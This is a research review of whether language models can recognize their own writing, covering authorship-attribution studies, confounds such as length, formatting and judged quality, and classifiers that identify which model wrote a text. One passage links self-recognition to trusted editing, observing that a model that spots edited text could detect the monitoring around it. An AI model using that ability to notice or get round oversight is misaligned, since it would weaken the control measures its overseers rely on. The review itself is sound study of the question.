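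Barkhordar and Thapa found the same behaviour with code. They showed 1,668 programs to GPT-5, which had written about a third of them, and it never answered "yes". For 5–10% of the programs it declined to answer, usually explaining that it could not know whether it had written the code. Bai and colleagues counted an answer as a claim of authorship if it contained the word "yes", so they would probably have counted such a refusal as a denial.

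GPT-5's denials are therefore weak evidence of what it can detect. When Barkhordar and Thapa made it choose between its own program and one by Grok 4 Fast, it picked its own 82% of the time, possibly by looking for docstrings. GPT-4 had likewise denied writing nearly all the news summaries, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own summaries than for the others. Bai and colleagues recorded only the final answers, so their results could not show such a difference in probability.

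However, reluctance to name themselves cannot explain the models' results on the list task. A model that identified every other author but never named itself would still be correct on about 90% of the texts. Actual accuracy was close to 10%, so the evaluators also failed on texts they had not written.

Models that often claimed authorship didn't recognize their own work much better either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast answered "yes" for 58% to 97% of the programs, depending on the benchmark and on which model had written them. When a model's own programs and those by other models are weighted equally, all five models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested were between 49% and 58% accurate. Grok 4 Fast had the best result on one set of data-analysis problems, where it claimed 89% of its own programs and 72% of those by other models.

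A model's tendency to deny authorship can vary between tests. Both studies used the same version of DeepSeek V3, which almost never claimed an essay but claimed a moderate share of the programs on every benchmark. The studies also used different prompts, so either the material or the prompts may have caused the difference. DeepSeek's rate of "yes" answers was never more than nine percentage points higher for its own programs than for those of other models.

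Evidence from a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, also suggests that reluctance isn't the whole explanation. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* compared Llama3-8b-Instruct with its base model. According to the summary in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the base model performed poorly, especially with single texts. Post-training could not have made the base model reluctant, so its poor performance must have had another cause, perhaps difficulty with the question itself.

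An evaluator that can recognize its own style and is willing to say so may still answer "no" because it assumes that few of the texts are its own. Suppose a text's style is three times as likely if the evaluator wrote the text as if another model did. If the evaluator assumes that one text in ten is its own, the odds are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%, and "no" is the better answer. If it knows that half of the texts are its own, the same evidence gives a probability of 75%, and it should say "yes". In the version with the list of authors, the prompt by Bai and colleagues suggested ten equally likely candidates. Their standard prompt gave no information about where the text came from, so the evaluator had even less reason to assume that the text was its own.

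St. Amand and colleagues removed this uncertainty by telling the evaluator that it had written half of the texts. They also showed it the original request and presented each text twice, swapping the digits that stood for "mine" and "not mine". Most models were still close to chance, but GPT-4.1 performed well on all four kinds of text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so on all but code. GPT-4.1 had not reliably recognized its own text in the study by Bai and colleagues, and the test may partly explain that failure. The two studies used different texts as well as different prompts, so the improvement may not be due to stating the proportion.

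The finding by Bai and colleagues applies to ten models from 2025 and to short essays on general subjects. Barkhordar and Thapa published their study in September 2026, but four of the five models they tested on single programs were small, fast or older, and GPT-5 never said "yes". None of these studies tested whether the newest models can recognize their own text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports that some of the newest models can name the developer behind a single text.

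## Length, quality and test format as explanations of the scores

Length is the simplest cue an evaluator could use. If a model usually writes more than other models, an evaluator could identify that model's texts by choosing the longer one in each pair, without noticing anything else about the style.

### Equalizing length

Ackerman and Panickssery examined length because their model, Meta's Llama3-8b-Instruct, did better than they had expected. They tested it on pairs of texts from four collections: the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and Dolly, a Databricks dataset in which people summarize Wikipedia articles or extract information from them. They used 1,188 texts from Dolly and 1,000 from each of the others. They gave the model each pair in both orders, along with the source text and the writer's instructions.

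On the original texts, the model picked its own text over a person's more often than chance in all four collections. It also picked its own over other models' texts, except among the continuations. But its texts differed in length from the human ones:

| Collection | Median length of own text relative to human text | Pairs in which own text was longer | Correlation between relative length and the model's preference for its own text |
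|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.5 | 98% | 0.10 |
| XSUM | 1.5 | 96% | 0.21 |
| Continuations | 1.4 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Dolly | 0.71 | 32% | 0.41 |

An evaluator that always chose the longer text would have been right 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 32% of the time on Dolly. The correlations show whether the model leaned further towards its own text when that text was longer relative to the human one. This tendency was strongest on Dolly, where the human text was usually longer, and almost absent on the continuations. The low figure for CNN/DailyMail may understate the model's reliance on length, because an evaluator that always chose the longer text with equal confidence would show almost no correlation there. Lengths also differed between models on CNN/DailyMail, where Llama 3's summaries were typically 1.6 times as long as GPT-3.5's but about as long as GPT-4's.

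Ackerman and Panickssery equalized text lengths in two ways. They first kept only texts that happened to be equally long across authors, then tried trimming texts to a set length. They trimmed every text because pairing a complete text with a truncated one would have given the model a new cue. Both methods produced similar results, and they reported the trimmed version because it left them more texts.

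After trimming, the model had little or no ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still reject texts by its own base model, which are sometimes garbled, and it still did better than chance at telling its own texts from those written by people. Its accuracy mostly fell but rose on Dolly, presumably because length no longer misled it. This rise is the best evidence that the model had been using length, because accuracy should have fallen on Dolly too if trimming had only removed evidence about style.

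Trimming discards part of the text, and filtering selects unusual texts, such as a wordy model's shortest summaries and a terse person's longest. But the filtered texts were complete and gave results similar to the trimmed ones, so lost text is unlikely to be the main reason the model failed to distinguish its own writing from other models'.

The base version of Llama 3 also used length, but it took greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text, even though its own news summaries were longer than the human ones. As a result, it did worse on the original summaries than on the trimmed ones. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model may have learned in post-training that it writes at length, in which case its use of length reflected real knowledge of itself. That is possible, but if both models merely guessed what a difference in length meant, they would have an even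 chance of guessing in opposite ways. The chat model could also have chosen the longer text because it seemed more thorough.

They also tested the model on single texts, comparing its probability of answering "Yes" for its own text with that for the human text, so chance is again 50%. The last column comes from a version without the source text or the instructions. For this version, they added answers to questions from the website Quora.

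| Collection | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Quora answers | – | – | 62.3% |

With context, the chat model was reliably above chance on every collection except Dolly, and the base model was at chance on all four. Context made no difference to accuracy on the continuations, which were about 400 tokens long. On XSUM, where each summary is a single sentence, removing the context lowered the chat model's accuracy from 61% to 41%, significantly below chance. The wording of that sentence must have misled it, so its success with context probably depended on something else, such as which facts from the article were in the summary.

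### Formatting, refusals and subject matter

Layout can reveal an author as easily as length can. Some experimenters clean up the texts afterwards, as Panickssery and colleagues did by stripping the bullet points from their summaries. Others give every author the same instructions. St. Amand and colleagues had all their models summarize articles from the how-to website WikiHow in one long, detailed paragraph with no other text, which rules out lists, headings and opening remarks. Instructions don't remove all of an author's habits, however. The programs Barkhordar and Thapa collected solved the same problems, but only some contained docstrings.

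Refusals are harder to remove, because they replace the whole answer. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the collections that St. Amand and colleagues used, has questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to fake a bank statement to get a loan. They asked the models to avoid brief dismissals, but OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B still refused most of the questions. It recognized its answers to these questions much better one at a time than in pairs, which St. Amand and colleagues attribute to the refusals. With single texts, an evaluator that often refuses could do well by claiming every refusal as its own. This rule would rely on a true fact about the evaluator, but it would fail against any other model that refused as often. In pairs, GPT-OSS 120B may have passed over its own refusal because the other model's answer looked better.

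An evaluator can use subject matter to pick out its own texts if they respond to different requests from the other texts. Most experiments avoid this by giving every author the same request. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, also kept most of the text the same. One model wrote a story, another model changed part of it, and the first model had to find the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. The story's subject and overall length don't help locate the change in this test. But a changed passage can clash with the text around it, so a reader could find it without knowing anything about the first model's style.

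### The same texts in six formats

St. Amand and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier studies disagreed, so they kept the texts the same and changed the test format. They used 21 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Three of the models can answer either directly or after written reasoning. Counting these twice gave 24 evaluators, though some formats used fewer. Each model responded to 250 prompts: 100 requests people had made to chatbots, 50 of the sensitive questions, 50 WikiHow articles to summarize and 50 programming problems.

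The formats differed in three respects:

- *Number of texts*: the evaluator saw either a pair or a single text.
- *Position in the conversation*: in the user-turn version, one message from the user contained the original request, the candidate text and the question. In the assistant-turn version, each candidate appeared as an earlier reply by the assistant, and the user then explained that another model's text had replaced one of two replies, or might have replaced the only one.
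- *Question*: the evaluator judged either authorship or quality. The quality question for a pair was which response it would "rate as higher quality", and for a single text, whether the response met its own standards.

St. Amand and colleagues tested recognition in four formats but quality in only two, because they asked about quality only in the user-turn version. The assistant-turn version resembles a safety technique called trusted editing, in which a weaker but trusted model rewrites part of a stronger model's output. If the stronger model can detect that it didn't write the edited part, it can also detect the monitoring.

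Accuracy was generally higher with pairs than with single texts, and higher when the text appeared in the user's turn than in the assistant's. The evaluators' scores also varied more in these easier formats. With pairs in the user's turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more on every kind of text, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the WikiHow summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several kinds of text.

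The format also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place on pairs to eighth on single texts, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth. St. Amand and colleagues give two reasons why scores on pairs are higher and more varied. First, a pair contains about twice as much text and lets the evaluator compare styles directly. Second, the evaluator can also compare quality, which helps strong models and hurts weak ones.

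This partly reconciles Bai and colleagues' low scores with single texts and Panickssery and colleagues' higher scores for GPT-4 with pairs. But St. Amand and colleagues included no human texts, so we can't tell from their results how much of the earlier success came from comparisons with human writing.

### How accuracy changes with the strength of the other model

To test the suggestion by Davidson and colleagues that evaluators claim the best answer, St. Amand and colleagues used Arena Elo scores, which rate a model's overall appeal from people's votes between pairs of answers. On the usual Elo scale, people prefer the answer of a model with a lead of d points with probability

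P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 50% for equal models and 64% for a lead of 100 points.

St. Amand and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the evaluators' accuracy:

y = βx + α

Here y is an evaluator's accuracy against a generator, and x is the evaluator's Elo score minus the generator's. The slope β is the same for all evaluators, while the intercept α differs for each evaluator on each kind of text. The intercept is the evaluator's predicted accuracy against a generator with the same Elo score, so an evaluator that does well against every generator gets a high intercept and does not make the slope steeper. The slope measures only how a given evaluator's accuracy changes as the generators get weaker.

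For pairs in the user's turn, the mean intercept was 0.599 and the slope was 0.15 per 100 Arena points. The predicted accuracy is therefore about 0.75 against a generator 100 points weaker and 0.45 against one 100 points stronger. It falls to 0.5 when the generator is 66 points stronger. The table gives the results for all four formats. One model had no Arena score, which left 23 evaluators in the user-turn formats and 12 in the assistant-turn formats.

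| Format | Mean intercept | Slope per 100 points | Predicted accuracy, rival 100 points weaker | Predicted accuracy, rival 100 points stronger | Evaluators with intercept above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn, pairs | 0.599 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 21 of 23 |
| User's turn, single texts | 0.540 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 19 of 23 |
| Assistant's turn, pairs | 0.598 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 12 of 12 |
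| Assistant's turn, single texts | 0.516 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 8 of 12 |

The slopes for single texts look shallower than those for pairs partly because of the scoring. Half of the score is the share of the evaluator's own texts that it labels as its own, which doesn't depend on who wrote the other texts. Only the half for texts it didn't write can change with the generator, which halves the slope. Doubling the slope gives about 0.12 for the user's turn and 0.10 for the assistant's, close to the slopes for pairs.

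The slope for user-turn pairs, 0.15 per 100 Elo points, is about what evaluators would produce if they used the quality heuristic and claimed whichever text seemed better. Near a gap of zero, the win rate predicted by the Elo formula rises by 0.14 per 100 points, so an evaluator that claimed whichever text people would vote for would have a slope of about 0.14 and an intercept of 0.5. The close match may be partly luck, since a model's judgments of quality can be more or less consistent than people's votes. But the quality heuristic explains why evaluators fall below 50% against much stronger models, which recognition alone would not.

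Once each evaluator had its own intercept for each kind of text, the Elo gap explained between 23% and 34% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The rest may include self-recognition, but it also includes chance variation, differences in how similar two models' styles are, and differences in quality that a single overall rating misses.

The quality questions provide more direct evidence. With pairs, evaluators that often rated their own text as better also tended to identify it as their own. Across the four kinds of text, one rate explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other (R²). With single texts the range was 4% to 75%, but scores for both questions were closer to 50% in that format, which would weaken any correlation. These figures don't show whether a model identifies a text as its own because it rates the text highly, or rates it highly because it recognizes it.

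### Whether an intercept above 0.5 shows recognition

St. Amand and colleagues conclude that quality is only part of the explanation, because most evaluators had an intercept above 0.5. They argue that quality should give the evaluator no advantage when two models have the same Elo score, so any accuracy above 0.5 in that case must come from something else. For pairs in the user's turn, the intercepts ranged from 0.440 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 0.784 for Qwen 3.0 80B. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above 0.5 for 17 of the 23 evaluators.

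Two models with equal Elo scores may still differ in the quality of individual texts. Elo averages over all kinds of requests, so one of the models may write much better code or summaries. This could explain why the intercepts vary, but not so easily why their mean is above 0.5. Suppose two equally rated models see the same 100 pairs of answers, with one answer from each model, and both pick the better answer as their own. If they agree that the first model's answer is better in 70 pairs, the first model scores 70% and the second 30%, so the average is still 50%. The average stays at 50% for any other split too, as long as all evaluators judge quality in the same way. For the mean to reach 0.599, the evaluators must disagree about which text to pick, with each tending to pick its own.

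That leaning could come from recognition or from a preference for a certain kind of writing. Post-training may shape both how a model writes and what it considers good writing. A model trained to give cautious, detailed answers might prefer such answers, and one trained to be brief might prefer brief ones. Each would then judge its own answer to be better and claim it for that reason. The mean intercept would be above 0.5 even if neither model could recognize its own writing. The strong correlation between recognition and preference fits this explanation well.

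The published regressions cover only the questions about authorship. Running the same regression on the evaluators' quality judgments could help to separate taste from recognition. If the intercept were again near 0.6, taste would be enough to explain the recognition result, whereas an intercept near 0.5 would mean that taste does not explain it.

St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or correctness. If all evaluators prefer longer texts, that preference would cancel out on average, as would a shared standard of quality. The effect of correctness might not cancel out. If an evaluator works through a programming problem and repeats the mistake it made in its own answer, it will judge that answer correct and the other one wrong. It could then identify the text as its own because it agrees with the content, regardless of the style.

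An evaluator's intercept is less reliable when the study includes no other models of similar strength. Llama 3.1 8B has an intercept of 0.643, higher than the 0.518 of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, yet it scored below chance on several kinds of text. Its Elo score is 1211 and the next-lowest in the study is 1293, so it was never compared with a rated model of about its own strength. Its intercept is therefore extrapolated from its low accuracy against much stronger models, and depends heavily on the assumption that every evaluator has the same slope. The confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the calculation ignores that the evaluators were compared against the same generators.

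St. Amand and colleagues also ran a check that relies less on the fitted line, keeping only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. In the full data for pairs of texts, the correlation between an evaluator's strength and its accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the kind of text. Among the closely matched models, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Strong models had therefore done well largely because most of their rivals were weaker. Closely matched models may still be able to recognize their own texts, since the correlation would also be low if they were all above chance to the same degree. Some were above chance, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 on single texts.

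Few comparisons remained after this restriction, and a larger share of them were between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, are only six points apart. Similar training could make such models harder to tell apart, so the restricted results do not separate the effect of equal quality from the effect of similar style.

Scores on single texts give another reason to doubt that a high intercept on pairs reflects a model's knowledge of its own style. In the scoring model that Davidson and colleagues used, accuracy is Φ(X/√2) on pairs and, for an evaluator without attribution bias, Φ(X/2) on single texts. Qwen 3.0 80B's intercept of 0.784 on pairs implies X ≈ 1.11 and an accuracy of 0.71 on single texts, but its actual intercept on single texts was 0.514. Gemini 2.5 Pro's intercept was 0.750 on pairs and also 0.514 on single texts. Either these models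 were strongly inclined to claim or deny texts regardless of who wrote them, or they needed a second text for comparison, which a model with a clear idea of its own style should need less.

Claude Opus 4.1 is the best candidate for an evaluator that recognizes its own style. It had the highest intercept in three of the four formats and the third-highest in the fourth:

| Evaluator | User's turn, pairs | User's turn, single texts | Assistant's turn, pairs | Assistant's turn, single texts |
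|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.722 | 0.615 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.784 | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.691 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.493 |

A result that holds across formats is less likely to come from one feature of the test. But a preference for its own style could also raise Claude Opus 4.1's scores in every format, including with single texts, if the model labeled the answers it rated highly as its own. GPT-4.1 did well only with single texts in the user's turn, and St. Amand and colleagues found no clear confound to explain why it did better on the conversational requests in that format.

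### Controls for a sound test

Each explanation of a good score calls for its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The evaluator detects machine-written text | Use texts by other models, including close relatives of the evaluator, and report comparisons with people separately |
| The evaluator remembers published human text | Use human texts written after the evaluator's training ended |
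| Length | Compare complete texts of equal length, then repeat the test with every text trimmed |
| Formatting and stock phrases | Give every author the same instructions and remove the differences that remain |
| Refusals | Leave out requests that any author refused, or report them separately |
| Subject matter | Have every author respond to the same request |
| Correctness | Use requests with no correct answer, or pairs in which both answers are correct |
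| Position of the texts or meaning of the answer labels | Show both orders and swap the labels |
| Attribution bias | Tell the evaluator what share of the texts is its own, weight own and foreign texts equally, and record probabilities as well as answers |
| Judged quality | Ask the evaluator about quality on the same pairs, and match the quality of individual texts |

Experimenters should report scores both before and after equalizing length or formatting. A model may have learned that it writes long answers, in which case the score after equalizing would understate its self-knowledge.

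Judged quality is the hardest to control, because the evaluator's own taste matters more than anyone else's rating. One approach is to ask the evaluator about quality and authorship in separate conversations, and look only at the pairs in which it preferred the other model's text. An evaluator that claims to have written whichever text it likes best should rarely claim its own text in these pairs. It may sometimes do so because its judgments are inconsistent, so the experimenters need to ask the quality question twice. Suppose the evaluator prefers the other text in 40 of 100 pairs. Asked about quality again, it switches to its own text in 6 of the 40. Asked about authorship, it claims its own text in 18 of them. Inconsistency can account for about 6 of those claims, which leaves about 12 that its preferences don't explain.

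Those 12 could still come from general knowledge of how different models write. To test this, the experimenters could show the same pairs to a different model of similar ability, tell it the evaluator's name, and ask which text the evaluator wrote. If the other model does equally well, a model doesn't need special access to itself to do the task.

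## Trained classifiers that identify which model wrote a text

A model's score at recognizing its own text is easier to interpret alongside the score of an external classifier. The classifier learns from labeled examples which writing habits go with which source. It wrote none of the texts itself, so it identifies their sources without self-knowledge.

Trained classifiers can be used for detection, which is deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text, or for attribution, which is identifying the model that wrote it. Attribution is closer to self-recognition. A classifier can be excellent at detection and poor at attribution, because AI texts may all differ from human writing in the same way.

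### How a classifier learns to name an author

Researchers build an attribution classifier in three steps:

1. They give the same prompts to every candidate model, so that subject matter doesn't reveal the author, and label each answer with the model that wrote it.
2. They train the classifier on most of the labeled answers.
3. They test it on the remaining answers, which it can't have memorized.

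The classifier first converts a text x into a list of numbers, h(x). These can be simple counts, such as how often each word occurs, or an embedding, which is a neural network's numerical representation of the text. For each candidate author k it also has a list of weights, wₖ, and it computes

P(k | x) = exp(wₖ · h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h(x))

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidates. Training adjusts the weights, and often the network that computes h(x) as well, to give the true author a higher probability. The trained classifier picks the candidate with the highest probability.

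### Telling five chat models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model to prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of mostly synthetic dialogues. They fine-tuned an embedding network on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the other 1,000.

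The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. With only two candidates, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier read one answer at a time, the format in which language models are usually worst at recognizing their own text.

The classifiers told four smaller open-weight models apart almost as easily, with 96.3% accuracy (chance was 25%). They reached 87.3% on web pages continued by the models' base versions, so some of the differences exist before post-training. They were also 88% to 99% accurate on prompts from other collections. But when Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart answers that one model gave under two sampling settings, accuracy never exceeded 60%. A model's habits therefore seem to change little with temperature, and an evaluator's text should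 remain characteristic of it even if the experimenters generated it at an unusual setting.

Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 63.1% between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions alone, where chance is 50%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for pairs of Llama models. Its classifier reached 61% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and 72% between the 70-billion-parameter version and Llama 4 Maverick.

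### Word choice, formatting and content

To find out which features identify a model, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered set. The alterations included paraphrasing, translating and summarizing, which they did with another language model, GPT-4o mini.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy for the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
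| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the model. A much simpler classifier that weighed only single words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. Using only the first token of an answer gave about 50% accuracy. GPT-4o favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on" and used common words such as "the" and "and" less often than the other models.

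Formatting is a weaker clue, though 73.1% accuracy is still far above chance. The clues overlap, so a classifier that loses one can still use another, and the accuracies in the table don't add up to a total.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. The translations are the better evidence, since they contain almost none of the original English words. But translation usually keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and the layout, so part of the 91.8% accuracy on translations may come from organization rather than what an answer claims. Summaries remove much of this organization, and accuracy drops to 58.1%.

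Modarres and colleagues separated the clues more finely by training classifiers on different groups of features. They had eight models, each from a different family, answer 799 open-ended prompts, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. "Stripped" text is text without its opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

| Features | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
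|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, length and punctuation | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and short letter sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Words and letter sequences were the best single group of features in every column and did nearly as well as all the features together. Stripping a text changes little of its meaning, but it lowered the embedding's score by 15 percentage points. The researchers infer that embeddings, which are supposed to capture meaning, also capture wording and style. This is another reason for caution about the claim that meaning identifies the author. Even so, the classifier was right about more than half of the answers after both treatments.

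Accuracy on the original answers was 81.4% in this study and 97.1% in the earlier one. This study had more candidate models, far fewer training texts and a simpler classifier, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that newer models write more alike.

### Identifying a source from how a text is organized

In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tested whether a text's organization is enough to identify its author. He collected 2,250 company blog posts written by people before ChatGPT's release and had a language model infer a short brief from each. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a post from every brief. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, filled in a long questionnaire about every post, including whether the thesis comes before the first section and whether the conclusion restates it. A classifier had to name each post's source using only the answers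 that didn't concern writing style. Its training data included no posts from the test companies.

The Spanish technology site Xataka reported that the system could name the model 79% of the time, which matches the 79.3% given in an earlier version of the paper. Madler has since removed 11 features that were sensitive to formatting differences between the human and AI posts, and the revised figure is 68.6%, so some of the original accuracy probably came from formatting.

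Both figures also cover six sources, because people count as one of them. A program that detected AI text perfectly but could only guess which model wrote it would score

⅙ × 1 + ⅚ × ⅕ = ⅓

or 33%, so the 16.7% for random guessing is too low a baseline for attribution. The classifier identified human posts almost perfectly. If it was right about 95% of them, it must have named the right model for about 63% of the AI posts, where guessing among the five would give 20%.

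The result is clear, but "organization" here includes the length of a post, and average length ranged from 1,064 words for Kimi to 1,541 for GPT-5.4. Madler tested posts of matched length only for detection (separating AI from human writing). He also measured detection after each model had reworded its own posts, and the score, an average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. Neither test shows how well organization would identify the model when posts are matched in length or reworded. Madler runs a company that helps businesses appear in AI search results, and he has published the questionnaire and code so that others can check the work.

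His study repeats a method from *StoryScope* (2026), which used narrative features, such as how neatly causes lead to effects, to attribute fiction to people or one of five models with 68.4% accuracy. The two studies' overall scores are nearly equal, but the models ranked differently. Claude's F1 score was 0.77 in fiction but 0.54 in blog posts, the lowest of the five. The way a model organizes text can be much more distinctive in one genre than in another.

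### New versions, unlisted models and borrowed styles

Model names stay the same while the models behind them change. To measure how this affects classifiers, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained classifiers on texts from one old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on three newer ones. They also tested the classifiers on patents and on answers from the question site Stack Exchange, which were absent from the training texts.

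The table compares Sun and colleagues' method with ATLAS, a new method by Ko and colleagues. ATLAS adapts one language model separately to each family's writing, then checks which adapted version best predicts the text, token by token. The last column gives the probability that Sun and colleagues' method, retrained to detect AI text, rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one.

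| Test texts | Sun and colleagues: right family | ATLAS: right family | Sun and colleagues: AI ranked above human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% | 100.0% |
| Both new | 65.3% | 74.3% | 99.2% |

Newer model versions hardly affected detection but lowered the older method's attribution score by 28 percentage points. Language models may have the same difficulty recognizing their own texts. For example, accurate knowledge of how earlier Claude models write could mislead the latest Claude.

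A classifier can also choose only among the models it was trained to identify. When Sun and colleagues trained one without Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. This shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match among the available options.

Training one model on another's output makes the two harder to separate. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Ko and colleagues tested their classifier on texts from six models publicly known to have been trained on the output of another model, their "teacher". For all six, the classifier attributed texts to the teacher more often than to any other model. It also attributed to Claude 84.7% of the texts by Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which has no publicly known teacher. This doesn't prove that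 Z.ai trained GLM on Claude's output, but an earlier version, GLM-4.5, often called itself Claude when Bai and colleagues asked who it was. A model that misidentifies itself this way could recognize its own style correctly and still give the wrong name.

### Text that imitates a human author

In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The tests measured only whether the detectors could distinguish AI text from human text, not whether they could identify the model. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages after reading five samples of an author's work and being told to imitate the style. They wrote another 297 on the same topics from a basic prompt.

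| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, imitation | Missed when imitating scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. The highest miss rate for a single model and genre was Pangram's 48% for Gemini's scientific passages, based on only 33 texts. FICS (2026), a research institute at the University of Florida, reports that after a simple change to the language model, commercial detectors could no longer separate its text from human writing.

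Imitating human writing probably also makes it harder for a model to recognize its own text, for example when it continues human texts in the Situational Awareness Dataset. Epoch AI's results support the idea that such texts contain fewer of a model's usual habits, but they don't show that the habits are gone. A text may pass for human and still differ from what another model would have written under the same instructions.

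### The argument from outside identification

When a classifier names authors reliably, the texts must contain enough information to do so. For two equally likely authors that produce a text x with probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the highest accuracy that any reader of the text could achieve is

½ + ¼ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It equals 50% if the two models write identically and 100% if they never produce the same text. Nobody can compute this sum for real models, but apart from sampling error, a classifier's accuracy on new texts can't exceed the limit. A high score therefore proves that the clues exist, whereas a low score may only mean that the classifier was weak. On the same five chat models, Sun and colleagues got anything from 90.5% to 97.1% depending on the embedding network.

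If a classifier succeeds on texts that a language model fails to recognize, the texts contained usable clues that the model didn't use correctly. GPT-3.5, for example, was near chance at recognizing its own news summaries until Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned it on labeled ones. Models can also miss clues to another model's writing. In the code that Barkhordar and Thapa collected, a one-line rule attributing the program without a docstring to Claude would have been right in nearly all the pairs, but GPT-5.3-Codex was usually wrong.

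The essays in Bai and colleagues' study probably also contained enough clues to identify the author, although the study's evaluators did no better than chance. When Sun and colleagues limited four models to one paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier still reached 93.0% accuracy. A classifier would presumably do worse on the essays, which had ten candidate authors, three of them from OpenAI, but it is unlikely to fall to chance.

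The comparison is somewhat unfair to the evaluators, because the classifier learned from labeled examples and they had none. An evaluator may detect that two texts differ in style without knowing which style is its own. A few examples may be enough to teach this, since the classifier by Sun and colleagues identified the correct model among four 40.3% of the time after training on only ten samples. A failed recognition test therefore suggests that the evaluator's training did not teach it to identify its own style, unless it recognized the text but avoided claiming authorship.

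If the classifier and the language model both succeed, the score alone can't show self-knowledge, since a program without a self achieved it too. The language model may still have self-knowledge, because the classifier learned from texts labeled by author, while the model had to find the answer another way. It may have used a self-model, but it may also have picked the better text or applied general knowledge of how various models write, as the newest models seem able to do when they name a text's developer.

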